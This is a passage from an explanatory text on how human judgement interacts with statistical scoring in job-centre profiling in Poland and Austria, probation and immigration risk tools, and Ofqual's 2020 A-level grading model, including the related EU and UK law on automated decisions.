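| Advisers | 53% | 59.7% |

53% found work, so predicting success for everyone would have been right 53% of the time. All three did better than that, and the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance. The advisers got the total almost exactly right but were wrong about individuals most often of the three.

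The jobseekers were far too optimistic about finding work. Almost half were 100% sure they would, and 66% of those did. Of the people who said 80%, 52% found work, and of those who said 50%, 29% did. But people who gave higher figures generally found work more often, so a formula could correct for the optimism by treating an answer of 100% as about 66%.

To test whether the human predictions added anything to the forest's, the researchers converted the forest's, adviser's and jobseeker's predictions to yes or no and combined them in a regression. The R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the regression accounts for, was 0.084 for the forest alone, 0.102 with the adviser's answer added, 0.130 with the jobseeker's added, and 0.140 with both. These values are all low because it is hard to predict who will find a job, but adding the jobseeker's answer raised the forest's R² by about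 half. Using the percentages that the forest and the jobseekers had originally given raised the R² for all three combined to 0.178.

The weights in the yes-or-no regression imply these chances of finding work:

| Forest | Jobseeker | Adviser says no | Adviser says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 61% | 71% |
| No | Yes | 37% | 47% |
| Yes | No | 36% | 46% |
| No | No | 12% | 22% |

A yes from the adviser raises the chance of finding work by ten percentage points in every row, but never from below 50% to above 50%. A job centre that only wants to know who is more likely than not to find work could therefore ignore the adviser and predict success whenever both the forest and the jobseeker do. That rule was right for 66.2% of the 1,158 people, about 17 more than the forest alone, but there were no new cases to test it on. If the centre ranks people for a limited number of training places,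 the adviser's ten points could matter more.

The advisers may have added less because they often judged people at the start of their search, whereas the jobseekers had been looking for a month or more. Some sound warnings may also look wrong because they led to help, as with the nurses' flags. But the advisers seemed to know something that was not in the records. Adding their assessment to the forest's inputs raised its c-statistic from 0.702 to 0.711, and a model trained to predict their assessments from the records did so only imperfectly.

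The jobseekers had no reason to distort their answers, because an independent company interviewed them, promised confidentiality and told them that only researchers would use the data. Van den Berg and colleagues recommend that job centres start collecting these forecasts and eventually use them as an input to the model. They suggest that the agency's own staff should not ask the question, because jobseekers might then answer strategically.

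That would help with people who want to please their adviser, but if the answers affect who gets support, jobseekers still have a reason to misstate their chances of finding work. Someone who wants a training course might say 30%, and someone who wants to be left alone might say 100%. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), which describes a randomised experiment in France, compares jobseekers' forecasts with whether they were working again within three months. If a job centre routinely used the errors in these forecasts to decide who gets help, jobseekers could learn which forecasts lead to support.

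### Points for answers in Poland

Polish job centres used interview answers as inputs to a scoring system from 2014 to 2019. Niklas describes the method in *Profiling the unemployed*, an article for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. The system took eight facts from a person's registration, such as age, disability and knowledge of foreign languages, and another 15 from an interview an adviser conducted at a computer. GISWatch, a series of reports on human rights and technology, says that each entry scored between 0 and 8 points. The total put the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

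The questions sounded open, but the adviser had to choose from a fixed list of answers, which had 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. If a woman explained that her mother was ill, the bus no longer ran and she had lost confidence after two rejections, the adviser had to pick one answer, and the system counted only that.

People in the third profile had less chance of getting help, so jobseekers and advisers both had reason to care about the total. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in that profile. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that some jobseekers and advisers adapted the answers to reach a particular profile. Such accounts don't establish how often this happened.

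Advisers could also change the profile after the system had assigned it, but according to Panoptykon they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Busy advisers may have accepted whatever the computer produced, or those who disagreed with a profile may have already changed it by choosing different answers. The Swiss loan officers with more experience of their system did something similar when they inflated answers that nobody checked instead of using an override. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that advisers agreed with the system.

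Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling excluded many unemployed people from support programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the profiling system in the Constitutional Tribunal, mainly because the government had decided which personal data to use when parliament should have done so in an act. The tribunal agreed in 2018, which helped lead the government to scrap profiling the following year. The case did not settle whether the profiles were accurate, or whether advisers who could change them but almost never did were really deciding anything.

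### Austria's score and the adviser's final say

Austrian courts have had to answer that last question. In 2016 the public employment service began developing a scoring system called AMAS, and it planned to make its use compulsory from January 2021. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a ruling by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, describes the system in detail. AMAS estimated the probability that a person would be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupation, work history, the regional labour market and how long the person had been registered. It then sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances.

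AMAS left out motivation, addiction, debt, housing and how well a person could help themselves. The adviser was supposed to discuss the score with the jobseeker, take these into account, and then choose the group. The adviser's observations were not inputs to the model, so they could affect the result only through an override.

Jobseekers in the group with low chances of finding work could still use 90% to 95% of the support on offer, but not the expensive specialised training, according to *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* on PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry.

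Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

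Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020, effective January 2021. It accepted that the employment service's guidelines gave advisers the final say, but pointed out that these were only internal rules and that some advisers might adopt the score without further thought. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, reasoning that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention.

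Three years later, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article more broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt and sends the score to banks, which decide whether to lend. The court ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank's choice depends heavily on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks rejected nearly all consumers whose scores were too low. The EU judges were worried that if only the bank counted as deciding, a rejected borrower could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank would usually not know how SCHUFA had worked out the score.

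Two weeks later, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied this reasoning to AMAS and overturned the 2020 judgment. It held that the advisers' final say does not settle the matter, because a bank also has the final say over a loan. The advisers' training might show that they did not rely on the score alone, but the score could still largely determine the group. The lower court had not established how advisers would use the score, so the case went back for another hearing. The judges added that if the score was decisive, the service would need a law authorising it, and that the act governing the service does not do so.

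On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban again, this time because it found that the advisers' role was substantive. PPC Land lists the reasons. Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing their chances. They were trained to look for what the score missed, such as debts or differences in qualifications that its three levels of education did not capture. They could, and sometimes had to, depart from the score, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. The service also tracked these corrections so that it could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the score.

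These are good rules, but the number of scores advisers changed during the pilot, which began in late 2018, would be better evidence of who was really deciding. Polish advisers could also change the result.

The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one. The employment service gained little from winning because it had to delete all the AMAS data after the ban, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* describes the project as definitively dead.

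### Entering the data, seeing the score, deciding

The Austrian authority had an easier case in September 2025. A consumer applied online for an energy contract, and the supplier confirmed the application, then rejected it about a minute later using a score from the credit agency KSV1870. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the authority found no human involvement in the rejection and applied Article 22 to the credit agency.

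Most cases are less clear, because a person is involved at some stage. Under joint guidelines that European data protection regulators issued in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply a score without any real influence on the result. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, says in its guidance on Article 22 that a process may still be solely automated "if a human inputs the data to be processed" and a system then makes the decision. The process is not solely automated if someone weighs up and interprets the result before applying it to the person. By this test, the work of a Polish adviser who typed in the answers and accepted the profile would not count as human involvement, however carefully she chose the answers.

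The guidance describes the older law. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Data entry still seems not to count as meaningful involvement, since a person can supply a fact without taking part in the decision. But British organisations may now make many more solely automated decisions, provided they inform the person and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, which many job centres would want to use.

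Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and disregard, override or reverse their output. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to judge people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, which probably covers job-centre profiling. A plain point score with weights that officials chose by hand may fall outside the Act's definition of AI. The Article 14 requirements do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports an amendment that postponed them to December 2027 for one set of high-risk systems and August 2028 for another.

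Article 14 requires that an override be possible, not that anyone use it. A system like Poland's could therefore meet that requirement even if advisers changed fewer than one result in a hundred, though Article 22 might still apply.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it would still leave open who counts as involved in a decision. Austria's data protection authority expected negotiations to take two to three years (Datenschutzbehörde, *Newsletter Nr. 3/2025*).

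### When the adviser becomes an input

If the Austrian service had asked advisers to rate each jobseeker's motivation from 1 to 5 and added the rating to AMAS, the predictions might have improved a little, judging by the German results. If advisers still chose the group afterwards, the 2025 ruling would probably still protect the system. They would only have to avoid counting poor motivation twice, once in the rating and again when choosing the group.

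If the formula, not the adviser, chose the group, her knowledge would still affect the result, but she would no longer make the decision. The service would then probably need a law authorising the automated decision, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof found none in the act that governs the service. Making the prediction more accurate in this way could therefore make the system unlawful.

One could reasonably call an adviser's motivation rating human involvement, because, unlike a date of birth, it is a judgement about a particular person and could move a jobseeker from one group to another. The SCHUFA and AMAS cases do not settle this, because neither score included an official's own rating. But the adviser may not know which group the rating will lead to, and cannot respond if the jobseeker objects to the result. The British regulator's statement and the words "in the taking of the decision"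 both suggest that a rating alone is not enough. *When is a decision automated?* argues that current legal categories fit poorly with systems that assist people without replacing them. Those categories also do not clearly cover a formula that uses an official's rating.

Adding inputs can weaken the safeguard even if the adviser keeps the final say. The Austrian court was persuaded partly because advisers had to look for things the score left out. Each time one of these becomes an input, the adviser has one less reason to depart from the score. If the score eventually included nearly everything she knew, she would rightly change it very rarely, and a court might struggle to distinguish her from an adviser who approves whatever the computer produces.

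When Article 22 applies, the law that authorises an automated decision has to let people state their case, challenge the result and have a person review it. They can also ask for an explanation of the logic involved. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) ruled that people have this right to an explanation only if an automated decision within the meaning of Article 22 has taken place. An Austrian jobseeker can therefore use it to find out how the score works if the formula sorts them, but not if an adviser truly decides.

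A job centre could thus use advisers' ratings as inputs and have a different adviser review any result that a jobseeker disputes. This would restore a human decision only for people who ask for one. A jobseeker who gets less support because the formula wrongly puts them in the high-chance group may never find out that there was anything to dispute.

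## Probation, child protection and immigration forms

Probation officers who fill in risk forms can change a person's result in the same two ways as Polish advisers could change a jobseeker's, by choosing different answers or by changing the result afterwards. Researchers can use arrest records to check whether the officers' changes were right.

Many probation services use the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI). An officer interviews the person, reads the file and answers 43 yes-or-no questions, each worth one point. Some answers come straight from the record, such as earlier convictions. Others need judgement, such as whether the person could make better use of his time or has a poor attitude to his sentence. The total places him in one of five bands, from very low to very high, which guides how closely the officer supervises him. A total of 19 is medium and 20 is high.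 An officer who thinks that a man with 19 points belongs in the high band can override the result and give a reason, or can change an answer to say that he could make better use of his time, which raises his total to 20.

The form's designers wanted officers to have some discretion. *The Recent Past and Near Future of Risk and/or Need Assessment* (Andrews, Bonta and Wormith, 2006) traces professional discretion to a statement of principles from 1990.

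### How overrides affect the predictions

When officers override a risk level, they usually raise it. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, studied about 26,000 Canadians assessed with the LS/CMI, a risk assessment form. Officers changed the risk level for 35.1% of those convicted of sexual offences and 15.1% of the others. Across both groups, they raised it in 14.9% of cases and lowered it in 1.6%. The final risk levels predicted every kind of reoffending less well than the original ones.

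The largest study covers US federal probation. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) followed 259,571 people whom officers had assessed between 2012 and 2017 with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. This form has 15 items, and the total score, from 0 to 18, places a person in a low, low/moderate, moderate or high risk band. Officers could override the band for set reasons, such as a conviction for a sexual offence, or at their own discretion with a written justification. A supervisor had to approve each override.

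Officers overrode 10.6% of the results, nearly always to a higher band. Among the people affected, the c-statistic for a new arrest within two years was 0.67 with the original bands and 0.56 with the adjusted ones. It fell from 0.66 to 0.51 for overrides based on a sexual offence, and from 0.67 to 0.63 for discretionary overrides.

The fall for sexual offences was almost inevitable because officers put 93% of these people in the high band, which leaves little way to rank them, whether or not the group is dangerous. A more informative test is whether people whom officers moved up had more arrests than similar people whom officers left alone. Cohen and colleagues matched the two groups on their scores for each part of the form, age, sex, race and court district. For discretionary overrides, their regression implies roughly the following.

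| Band from the form's total | New arrest within two years, no override | New arrest within two years, discretionary override |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6–7% | 7.4% |
| Low/moderate | 17% | 20.6% |
| Moderate | 27% | 29.3% |

The officers' discretionary overrides therefore seem to have contained a little information. They were associated with odds of arrest about 1.2 times as high, but moving someone up one band treats the odds as 1.6 to 3 times as high. A formula that used the override as an input would have raised the estimated risk for a person in the low band from about 6.5% to 8%, whereas the officer's decision put that person among people with a risk of about 17%. Overrides based on a sexual offence contained no such information, since these people had no more arrests than their matches.

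Closer supervision may have prevented some arrests, which would make the officers' judgement look worse than it was. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the arrest rate among people with overrides was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted bands. But the two rates would be equal whatever supervision did, because both cover the same 27,480 people and the same arrests. Closer supervision can also uncover more offences, so it is hard to say which way the bias runs.

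The officers' written reasons help explain why the overrides added so little. More than half concerned something the form already scored, such as drug problems or criminal history, so the same evidence was counted twice. Other reasons were not predictions. In 8.9% of the discretionary overrides with a recorded reason, officers mentioned location monitoring, which takes up their time however risky the person is.

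Cohen and colleagues review two smaller studies of overrides. In a 2018 Canadian study of 3,646 people, officers made 237 overrides and lowered the risk level in 144 of them, but the adjusted levels still predicted less well than the original ones. In Ohio, officers overrode the results for 7% of 11,008 young people, and the loss of accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

### The case for letting officers decide

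These studies test the frequent overrides that officers make in practice, so they do not show that an officer should ignore a rare and decisive fact. Developers of such forms suggest limiting overrides to 10% of cases, or even 2% to 3%. Officers who changed a third of the results for people convicted of sexual offences were applying a general view of a type of offender, which developers could have tested and weighted in the formula.

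Officers may also care about how serious a new offence would be, but Cohen and colleagues counted any new arrest, from shoplifting to murder, excluding technical violations of supervision. An officer who watches a man closely because he once attacked a stranger may accept that he is unlikely to do it again and still think the harm would be too great to risk. That is a good reason for more supervision, but a service could record it separately instead of calling the man high-risk.

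**Structured professional judgement** gives the assessor a larger role. A guide lists the risk factors to consider but sets no points or cut-offs for the final rating. The assessor records which factors are present and how they matter in this case, describes what the person might do and in what circumstances, and rates the risk as low, moderate or high. Supporters argue that the purpose is to prevent violence, and that nobody can tell from a total score of 23 whether to find a man a job or keep him away from his former wife.

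Some evidence suggests that these ratings add information. In 2003, Kevin Douglas, James Ogloff and Stephen Hart studied 100 psychiatric patients released from a forensic hospital. Assessors had used the HCR-20, a guide with 20 risk factors for violence, and their final ratings improved the prediction of violence beyond the sum of the 20 factors. Jackson's thesis at Simon Fraser University examined a similar guide for sexual violence, using 100 men who had attended a treatment programme. Over about ten years the guide predicted reoffending well, and different assessors agreed closely on the overall ratings. Samples of 100 are too small to show which method predicts best, and an officer with a heavy caseload may not rate people as carefully as these assessors did.

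In both studies the final rating followed a systematic review of the evidence, whereas a federal officer could override a total because of one item already counted in it. A service could also use a rating of this kind as a model input alongside the form's total.

Cohen and colleagues defend overrides on more practical grounds. If officers could not override the form, they might ignore its band when deciding how to supervise people, or change the scores. They conclude that officers should keep the power to override but use it sparingly.

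### Scoring towards a result

Some probation officers change the item scores even though they can override the total. Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull (2009), in *Negotiated Risk*, describe Canadian officers who scored items to reach the result they thought right. The total then looks calculated, although the officer chose the result first.

Gillingham and Humphreys (2010) observed child protection workers in Queensland, Australia, who used four standard tools to decide how to respond to reports about children. The workers did not use the tools as the designers had intended, and some filled them in to fit decisions they had already made. The tools also tended to hold back the development of the workers' own expertise. Gillingham (2014) reports that one of them, a family risk evaluation, was "just another form to fill in" and did not help to identify the children most in need. The Queensland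 Government's *Structured Decision Making* (2024), a policy in force since April 2025, lists three forms, which do not include the family risk evaluation.

Loan officers changed figures to earn a bonus, but a child protection worker usually gains nothing from a family's score. She may change it to advocate for the family, raising it because she thinks only a high score will get them help, or lowering it because she thinks an investigation would do more harm than good. Probation officers can do this too, for example by scoring a man leniently so that he doesn't lose his job over reporting appointments.

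Fear of blame is a more self-interested motive, and it would explain why most overrides raise the risk rating. If an officer rates a man as low-risk and the man then kills someone, the officer will have to explain the rating, but nobody will ask about a man rated high-risk who did nothing. Sincere caution would produce the same pattern.

Self-interest and advocacy call for different remedies. Self-interest tends to push scores in one direction, so a formula can subtract part of the bias, as a bank can with inflated ratings. Advocacy raises scores for some families and lowers them for others, depending on what the worker thinks each family needs, so the total measures a mix of danger and need. Rewarding accurate predictions would do little, because an advocate is not trying to predict. It might help to ask workers separately how likely harm is and what help the family should get, and to let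 the second answer affect the decision directly.

Interviews and observation can show that officers choose scores to reach the result they want, but not how often. An agency could estimate how often from people's total scores. If officers did not do this, there would be no reason for far more people to score 20 on the LS/CMI than 19, so a sudden jump at the cut-off of 20 would suggest that officers had added a point.

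### The immigration detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a computerised form, the Risk Classification Assessment, to help decide whether to detain a person during their immigration case. An officer enters the answers to up to 178 questions, according to BuzzFeed News. The program takes criminal history mostly from databases, and details such as family and housing from an interview. It scores the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, then combines the scores into a recommendation. The officer can record a disagreement, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

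For *Manipulating Risk* (2020), Evans and Koulish obtained ICE's scoring rules after years of requests and a lawsuit. The rules had reached every field office by January 2013, and ICE changed them substantially in January 2014 and February 2015. In June 2017 it removed the option of recommending release.

The effect is easiest to see for a woman with no criminal record or charges. She lives with close relatives, has been at the same address for more than six months, and has a US citizen child and a lawyer.

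| Date of assessment | She entered without permission a year earlier | She entered without permission ten years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Release | Release |
| Late 2014 | Release | Release |
| March 2015 | Supervisor decides | Release |
| Late 2017 | Release not available | Release not available |

In 2013 her ties to the community gave her −5 points for the risk of absconding, just enough to count as low risk, and a year later they gave her −10. From February 2015, anyone who had entered without permission after 1 January 2014 got 14 points, and 9 was enough to count as high risk. Her family, child and address now took off 3 points in total, and having a lawyer took off none. The new rules also stopped counting whether a person had absconded before. By changing the weights, the agency had removed most of the influence the officer's interview had on the recommendation.

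ICE made the 2014 changes so that supervisors would override the tool less often. It raised the danger score for some offences, gave more credit for family ties, and lowered the thresholds for medium and high danger. ICE adjusted its rules to match the decisions supervisors were already making, whereas a hospital or bank would refit its formula to what happened to patients or borrowers. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the weights and received no document that showed any.

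A low override rate can also be misleading here. The 2014 rules changed some recommendations to detain into referrals to the supervisor, who could then detain or release the person without having to justify an override. The number of overrides would fall even if supervisors decided every case as before.

The tool's first version did not recommend detaining people with a special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or a serious illness, except in a few cases such as mandatory detention. Evans and Koulish report, from the department's figures, that ICE detained 63% of vulnerable people who were not subject to mandatory detention. Many of these decisions were probably not overrides, because the tool had left them to the supervisor.

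For New York, ACLU's *NYCLU Lawsuit* reports that ICE released about 47% of people rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, but only 3% between then and September 2019. These figures come from the organisations suing ICE. The fall also followed President Trump's order to stop releasing people while their cases continued, so the new rules may not have caused it. In ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, an ICE spokesman confirms that the agency had removed the release option but says the tool could still refer the decision to an officer, which means officers could still release people, though in New York they almost never did.

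More recently ICE has set aside its own earlier assessments. ACLU of Northern California's *Garro Pinchi et al v. Noem et al*, an account by lawyers for the plaintiffs, states that in May 2025 agents began arresting people at court hearings and check-in appointments without new information that they were dangerous or likely to flee.

### Scoring without an officer

Minnesota's prisons automated the risk scoring that staff had done by hand. Their tool, the Minnesota Screening Tool Assessing Recidivism Risk (MnSTARR), uses information that the prison system mostly has on file. Duwe and Rocque (2017), in *Effects of Automating Recidivism Risk Assessment on Reliability, Predictive Validity*, compared manual and automated scores for the same kind of assessment, using people released in 2014.

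The staff scored consistently, with intraclass correlations, which are 1 when two scorers always agree, ranging from 0.81 to 0.94. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, a US federal agency, counts 0.75 or more as excellent and reports that fewer than 4% of studies of such tools check agreement. Yet the automated scores predicted reoffending significantly better, and predictions became worse as the scorers disagreed more.

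Random scoring errors weaken a form's predictions. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, the form's correlation with the outcome is multiplied by the square root of its reliability. At a reliability of 0.81, the lower end of Minnesota's range, a form that would correlate 0.30 with reoffending if scored perfectly would correlate 0.30 × √0.81 = 0.27. Officers who choose scores to reach a particular result make errors that are not random, which can weaken the predictions more.

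Duwe and Rocque estimate that each dollar spent on automation would return at least $4.35 within a year and up to $21.74 after five years, mostly because staff would no longer spend time on scoring. This was a forecast, and Duwe worked for the department that built the tool. Automation also makes it easier to recheck the tool. The Minnesota Department of Corrections' *MnSTARR 3.0 Revalidation Final Report* covers 91,942 assessments of men and 10,620 of women.

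In *Automated Offender Risk Assessment*, Wormith (2017) welcomes the growth of research on risk assessment but raises questions about the approach. He helped design the LS/CMI, which depends on an interview. A fully automated score leaves out whatever only an interview reveals. A database may show that a man has a job and an address, but not that he hates the job or has moved back in with the brother he used to steal cars with.

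It is unclear whether facts gathered in interviews improve the prediction. In 2007, Robert Barnoski and Elizabeth Drake of the Washington State Institute for Public Policy tested a form based only on fixed facts, mainly criminal history. It predicted new felonies more accurately than the LSI-R, an older relative of the LS/CMI that needs an interview. But the new form also used the criminal record in more detail, so the comparison does not show that the interview was useless. The earlier study of Pennsylvania parolees also suggests that interviews add little, since interviewers' ratings barely predicted failure.

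However, a 2016 study of US federal probation by Cohen, Lowenkamp and Scott VanBenschoten found that people whose risk level fell between two assessments were less likely to reoffend than people who started in the same band and stayed there, except among those already in the lowest band. Past convictions cannot disappear, so the improvement must have come from things that change, such as work, drug use and friends. An officer learns about some of these by talking to the person, though payroll data and drug tests could reveal others.

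A probation service could find out whether interview answers improve predictions in its own area by comparing predictions made with and without them. The answers would need to come from officers whose scores had real consequences.

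## Teachers' rankings in England's 2020 exam grades

In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to rank their pupils, so a teacher could move one pupil up only by moving another down. A probation officer, by contrast, can add a point to one man's score without changing anyone else's.

Pupils in England usually take A levels at 18, most of them in three subjects. Grades run from A* to E, with U for a fail, and universities make offers conditional on particular grades. On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), schools instead submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have got in each subject's exam, and the pupil's rank among those they had given the same grade. For each school, the exam boards then combined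 these ranks into one list per subject, from the strongest pupil to the weakest. Ofqual told schools not to reveal the grades or ranks to pupils or parents, who might have put pressure on teachers.

The Education Secretary had also directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades as similar as possible to that of earlier years. Ofqual therefore needed a way to use what teachers knew about their pupils without accepting the teachers' view of how many deserved an A.

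### Why Ofqual wanted a ranking

In the research that Ofqual reviewed, teachers' forecasts of grades were right about half the time, too high about a third of the time and too low about a sixth. Yet the forecasts had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.85 with the actual grades. A teacher who predicts one grade too high for every pupil still ranks them correctly. Ofqual also argued that comparing two pupils is easier than comparing one pupil with the standard for a B, which is abstract and differs from teacher to teacher.

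The correlations may overstate how well teachers rank pupils within a class. If the correlations were calculated across many schools, part of each one comes from differences between schools.

Predicted grades can be too high even if every teacher is honest. Suppose each of ten pupils has an 80% chance of a B and a 20% chance of having a bad day and getting a C. Each pupil's most likely grade is a B, so a careful teacher predicts ten Bs, although the expected result is eight Bs and two Cs. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

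### From past results to this year's grades

Ofqual's model began with the school's own results in the subject, over three years in the case of A levels. It then adjusted them for any change in the pupils' earlier results at GCSE, the exams that pupils take at 16. For each grade, the predicted share of pupils with that grade or better was

*c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*).

Here *c* is the share in the school's past results. The model used national data to estimate the share expected from the school's current pupils (*q*) and its past pupils (*p*), given their GCSE results. The factor *r* is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results the boards could find, using the lower of the figures for current and past pupils. In Ofqual's example, 42.7% of a school's past pupils had a B or better, *q* was 43.7%, *p* was 38.3% and *r* was 0.89, so the prediction rose to 47.5%.

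The ranking then determined who got which grade. For example, a school might have ten history pupils whose GCSE results match those of its previous 30. Of those 30, three got an A, nine a B, twelve a C and six a D. The ten pupils would therefore get one A, three Bs, four Cs and two Ds between them.

| Rank | Teacher's grade | Calculated grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A* | A |
| 2 | A | B |
| 3 | B | B |
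| 4 | B | B |
| 5 | B | C |
| 6 | C | C |
| 7 | C | C |
| 8 | C | C |
| 9 | C | D |
| 10 | D | D |

The teacher's grades have no effect on the last column. If she had predicted an A* for everybody, the calculated grades would be the same.

The last step adjusted the national totals. The model spaced the pupils within each grade evenly along an imaginary 100-mark scale, and Ofqual then set one national boundary for each grade. In the example, the second-ranked pupil is 83 marks above the bottom of the B range and the fourth-ranked pupil is 17 above it. If the national boundary for a B moved up by 20 marks, the fourth-ranked pupil would drop to a C.

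### Small groups

Past results are a poor guide when a school has taught only a few pupils. Ofqual measured the size of a group as 2*nm* / (*n* + *m*), where *n* is this year's number of pupils and *m* is the total over the past years. If the size was below 5, the pupils got their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the model combined the distribution of the teachers' grades with its own prediction, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − size) / 10. Above 15, the teachers' grades had no weight.

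The ten history pupils, with 30 predecessors, have a calculated size of exactly 15, the point at which their teacher's grades get no weight. A group of six with twelve predecessors has a calculated size of 8, so its teacher's grades get a weight of 0.7.

Since teachers' grades were generous, this rule favoured subjects with small classes. In German, 70% of schools had groups so small that the teachers' grades stood, and the share of pupils with an A or better was 15.8 percentage points above the national prediction. In mathematics, 9% of schools had such groups, and the share was 0.4 points above the prediction. The share of entries with an A or better rose by 4.7 points at independent schools, which often teach small groups, and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, which often teach large ones.

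Ofqual had foreseen that pupils in small groups would be graded generously. It could have lowered grades elsewhere until the national totals matched, but pupils in large groups would then have received lower grades because of that generosity.

### How far the model changed the grades

These are the A-level figures for England, as percentages of all entries:

| | A* | A or better | B or better | E or better |
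|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results in 2019 | 7.7 | 25.2 | 51.1 | 97.5 |
| Teachers' grades in 2020 | 13.9 | 37.7 | 64.9 | 99.7 |
| Calculated grades in 2020 | 8.9 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 98.2 |

The model lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, about 281,000 results, and raised 2.2%. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of the final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. But that figure includes the 35.6% of entries that the model lowered by one grade, and one grade can decide whether a pupil gets into university.

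Teachers predicted a fail for 0.3% of entries and the model gave one to 1.8%, a difference of about 11,000 results. Some entries fail every year (2.5% in 2019), but teachers rarely predict which ones. The model gave the fails to the pupils teachers had ranked lowest in schools where pupils had failed before.

Ofqual tested the model by predicting 2019 grades, which it already knew. The model predicted exactly the right grade for 68% of history pupils, 61% of mathematics pupils and 52% of drama pupils. Among schools with at least ten entries, it was within one grade for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 subjects. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to ordinary marking, since two examiners can also give the same script different grades.

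However, the test assumed that the schools' rankings were correct. Any mistakes teachers made in ranking their pupils in 2020 would have added to these errors, and nobody could measure how large those mistakes were.

### Rankings compared with ratings

A teacher who predicts grades can be generous to every pupil, just as Swiss loan officers can mark every firm's management as "above average". If she ranks her pupils instead, she can raise the fifth history pupil to a B only by placing that pupil above the fourth, who then loses it. She can still favour a pupil she likes, but she cannot raise the class's grades overall by giving everyone the benefit of the doubt.

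Favouritism within the list is harder to correct. Ofqual promised not to change any school's order, so any bias in the order carried over into the grades. The one exception was for private candidates, who typically have a looser tie to the school where they take their exams. Schools might have ranked them low to keep the better grades for their own pupils. Ofqual therefore calculated the other pupils' grades without the private candidates and added them afterwards, which removed the reason to rank them low.

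The main weakness of a ranking is that it doesn't show how strong the group is as a whole. Suppose the ten history pupils are an unusually strong year who would have earned three As, four Bs and three Cs, and their teacher has ranked them perfectly. If their GCSE results look like those of earlier pupils, the model still gives them one A, three Bs, four Cs and two Ds. Seven of the ten get a grade that is too low, though all ten are within one grade of the right one. A ward nurse who ranked her patients by how worried she was would have the same problem, because someone would come top even on a night when nobody was in danger.

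Predicted grades are higher when a year group is strong, but also when a teacher is generous, and Ofqual had no evidence that could separate the two. A short national test might have done so, but schools were closed to most pupils. The GCSE adjustment helps only if the improvement had already appeared at 16, so it doesn't account for gains from a better teacher hired since then.

Ofqual considered giving credit to schools whose results had been rising but decided against it. In its earlier analysis of GCSE results, only 0.8% of schools had improved by more than the national average change two years running, so a past rise was a poor reason to expect another.

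### The withdrawal

*A-Levels 2020* (2020), published by the higher education think tank HEPI three days before the results came out, set out the case against the grading system. Pupils had to compete with their classmates for a limited number of grades, and that number depended on the merits of earlier pupils. The paper quotes the analyst Dennis Sherwood, who thought it would have been more honest to send each school its allocation of grades and ask only who should get them.

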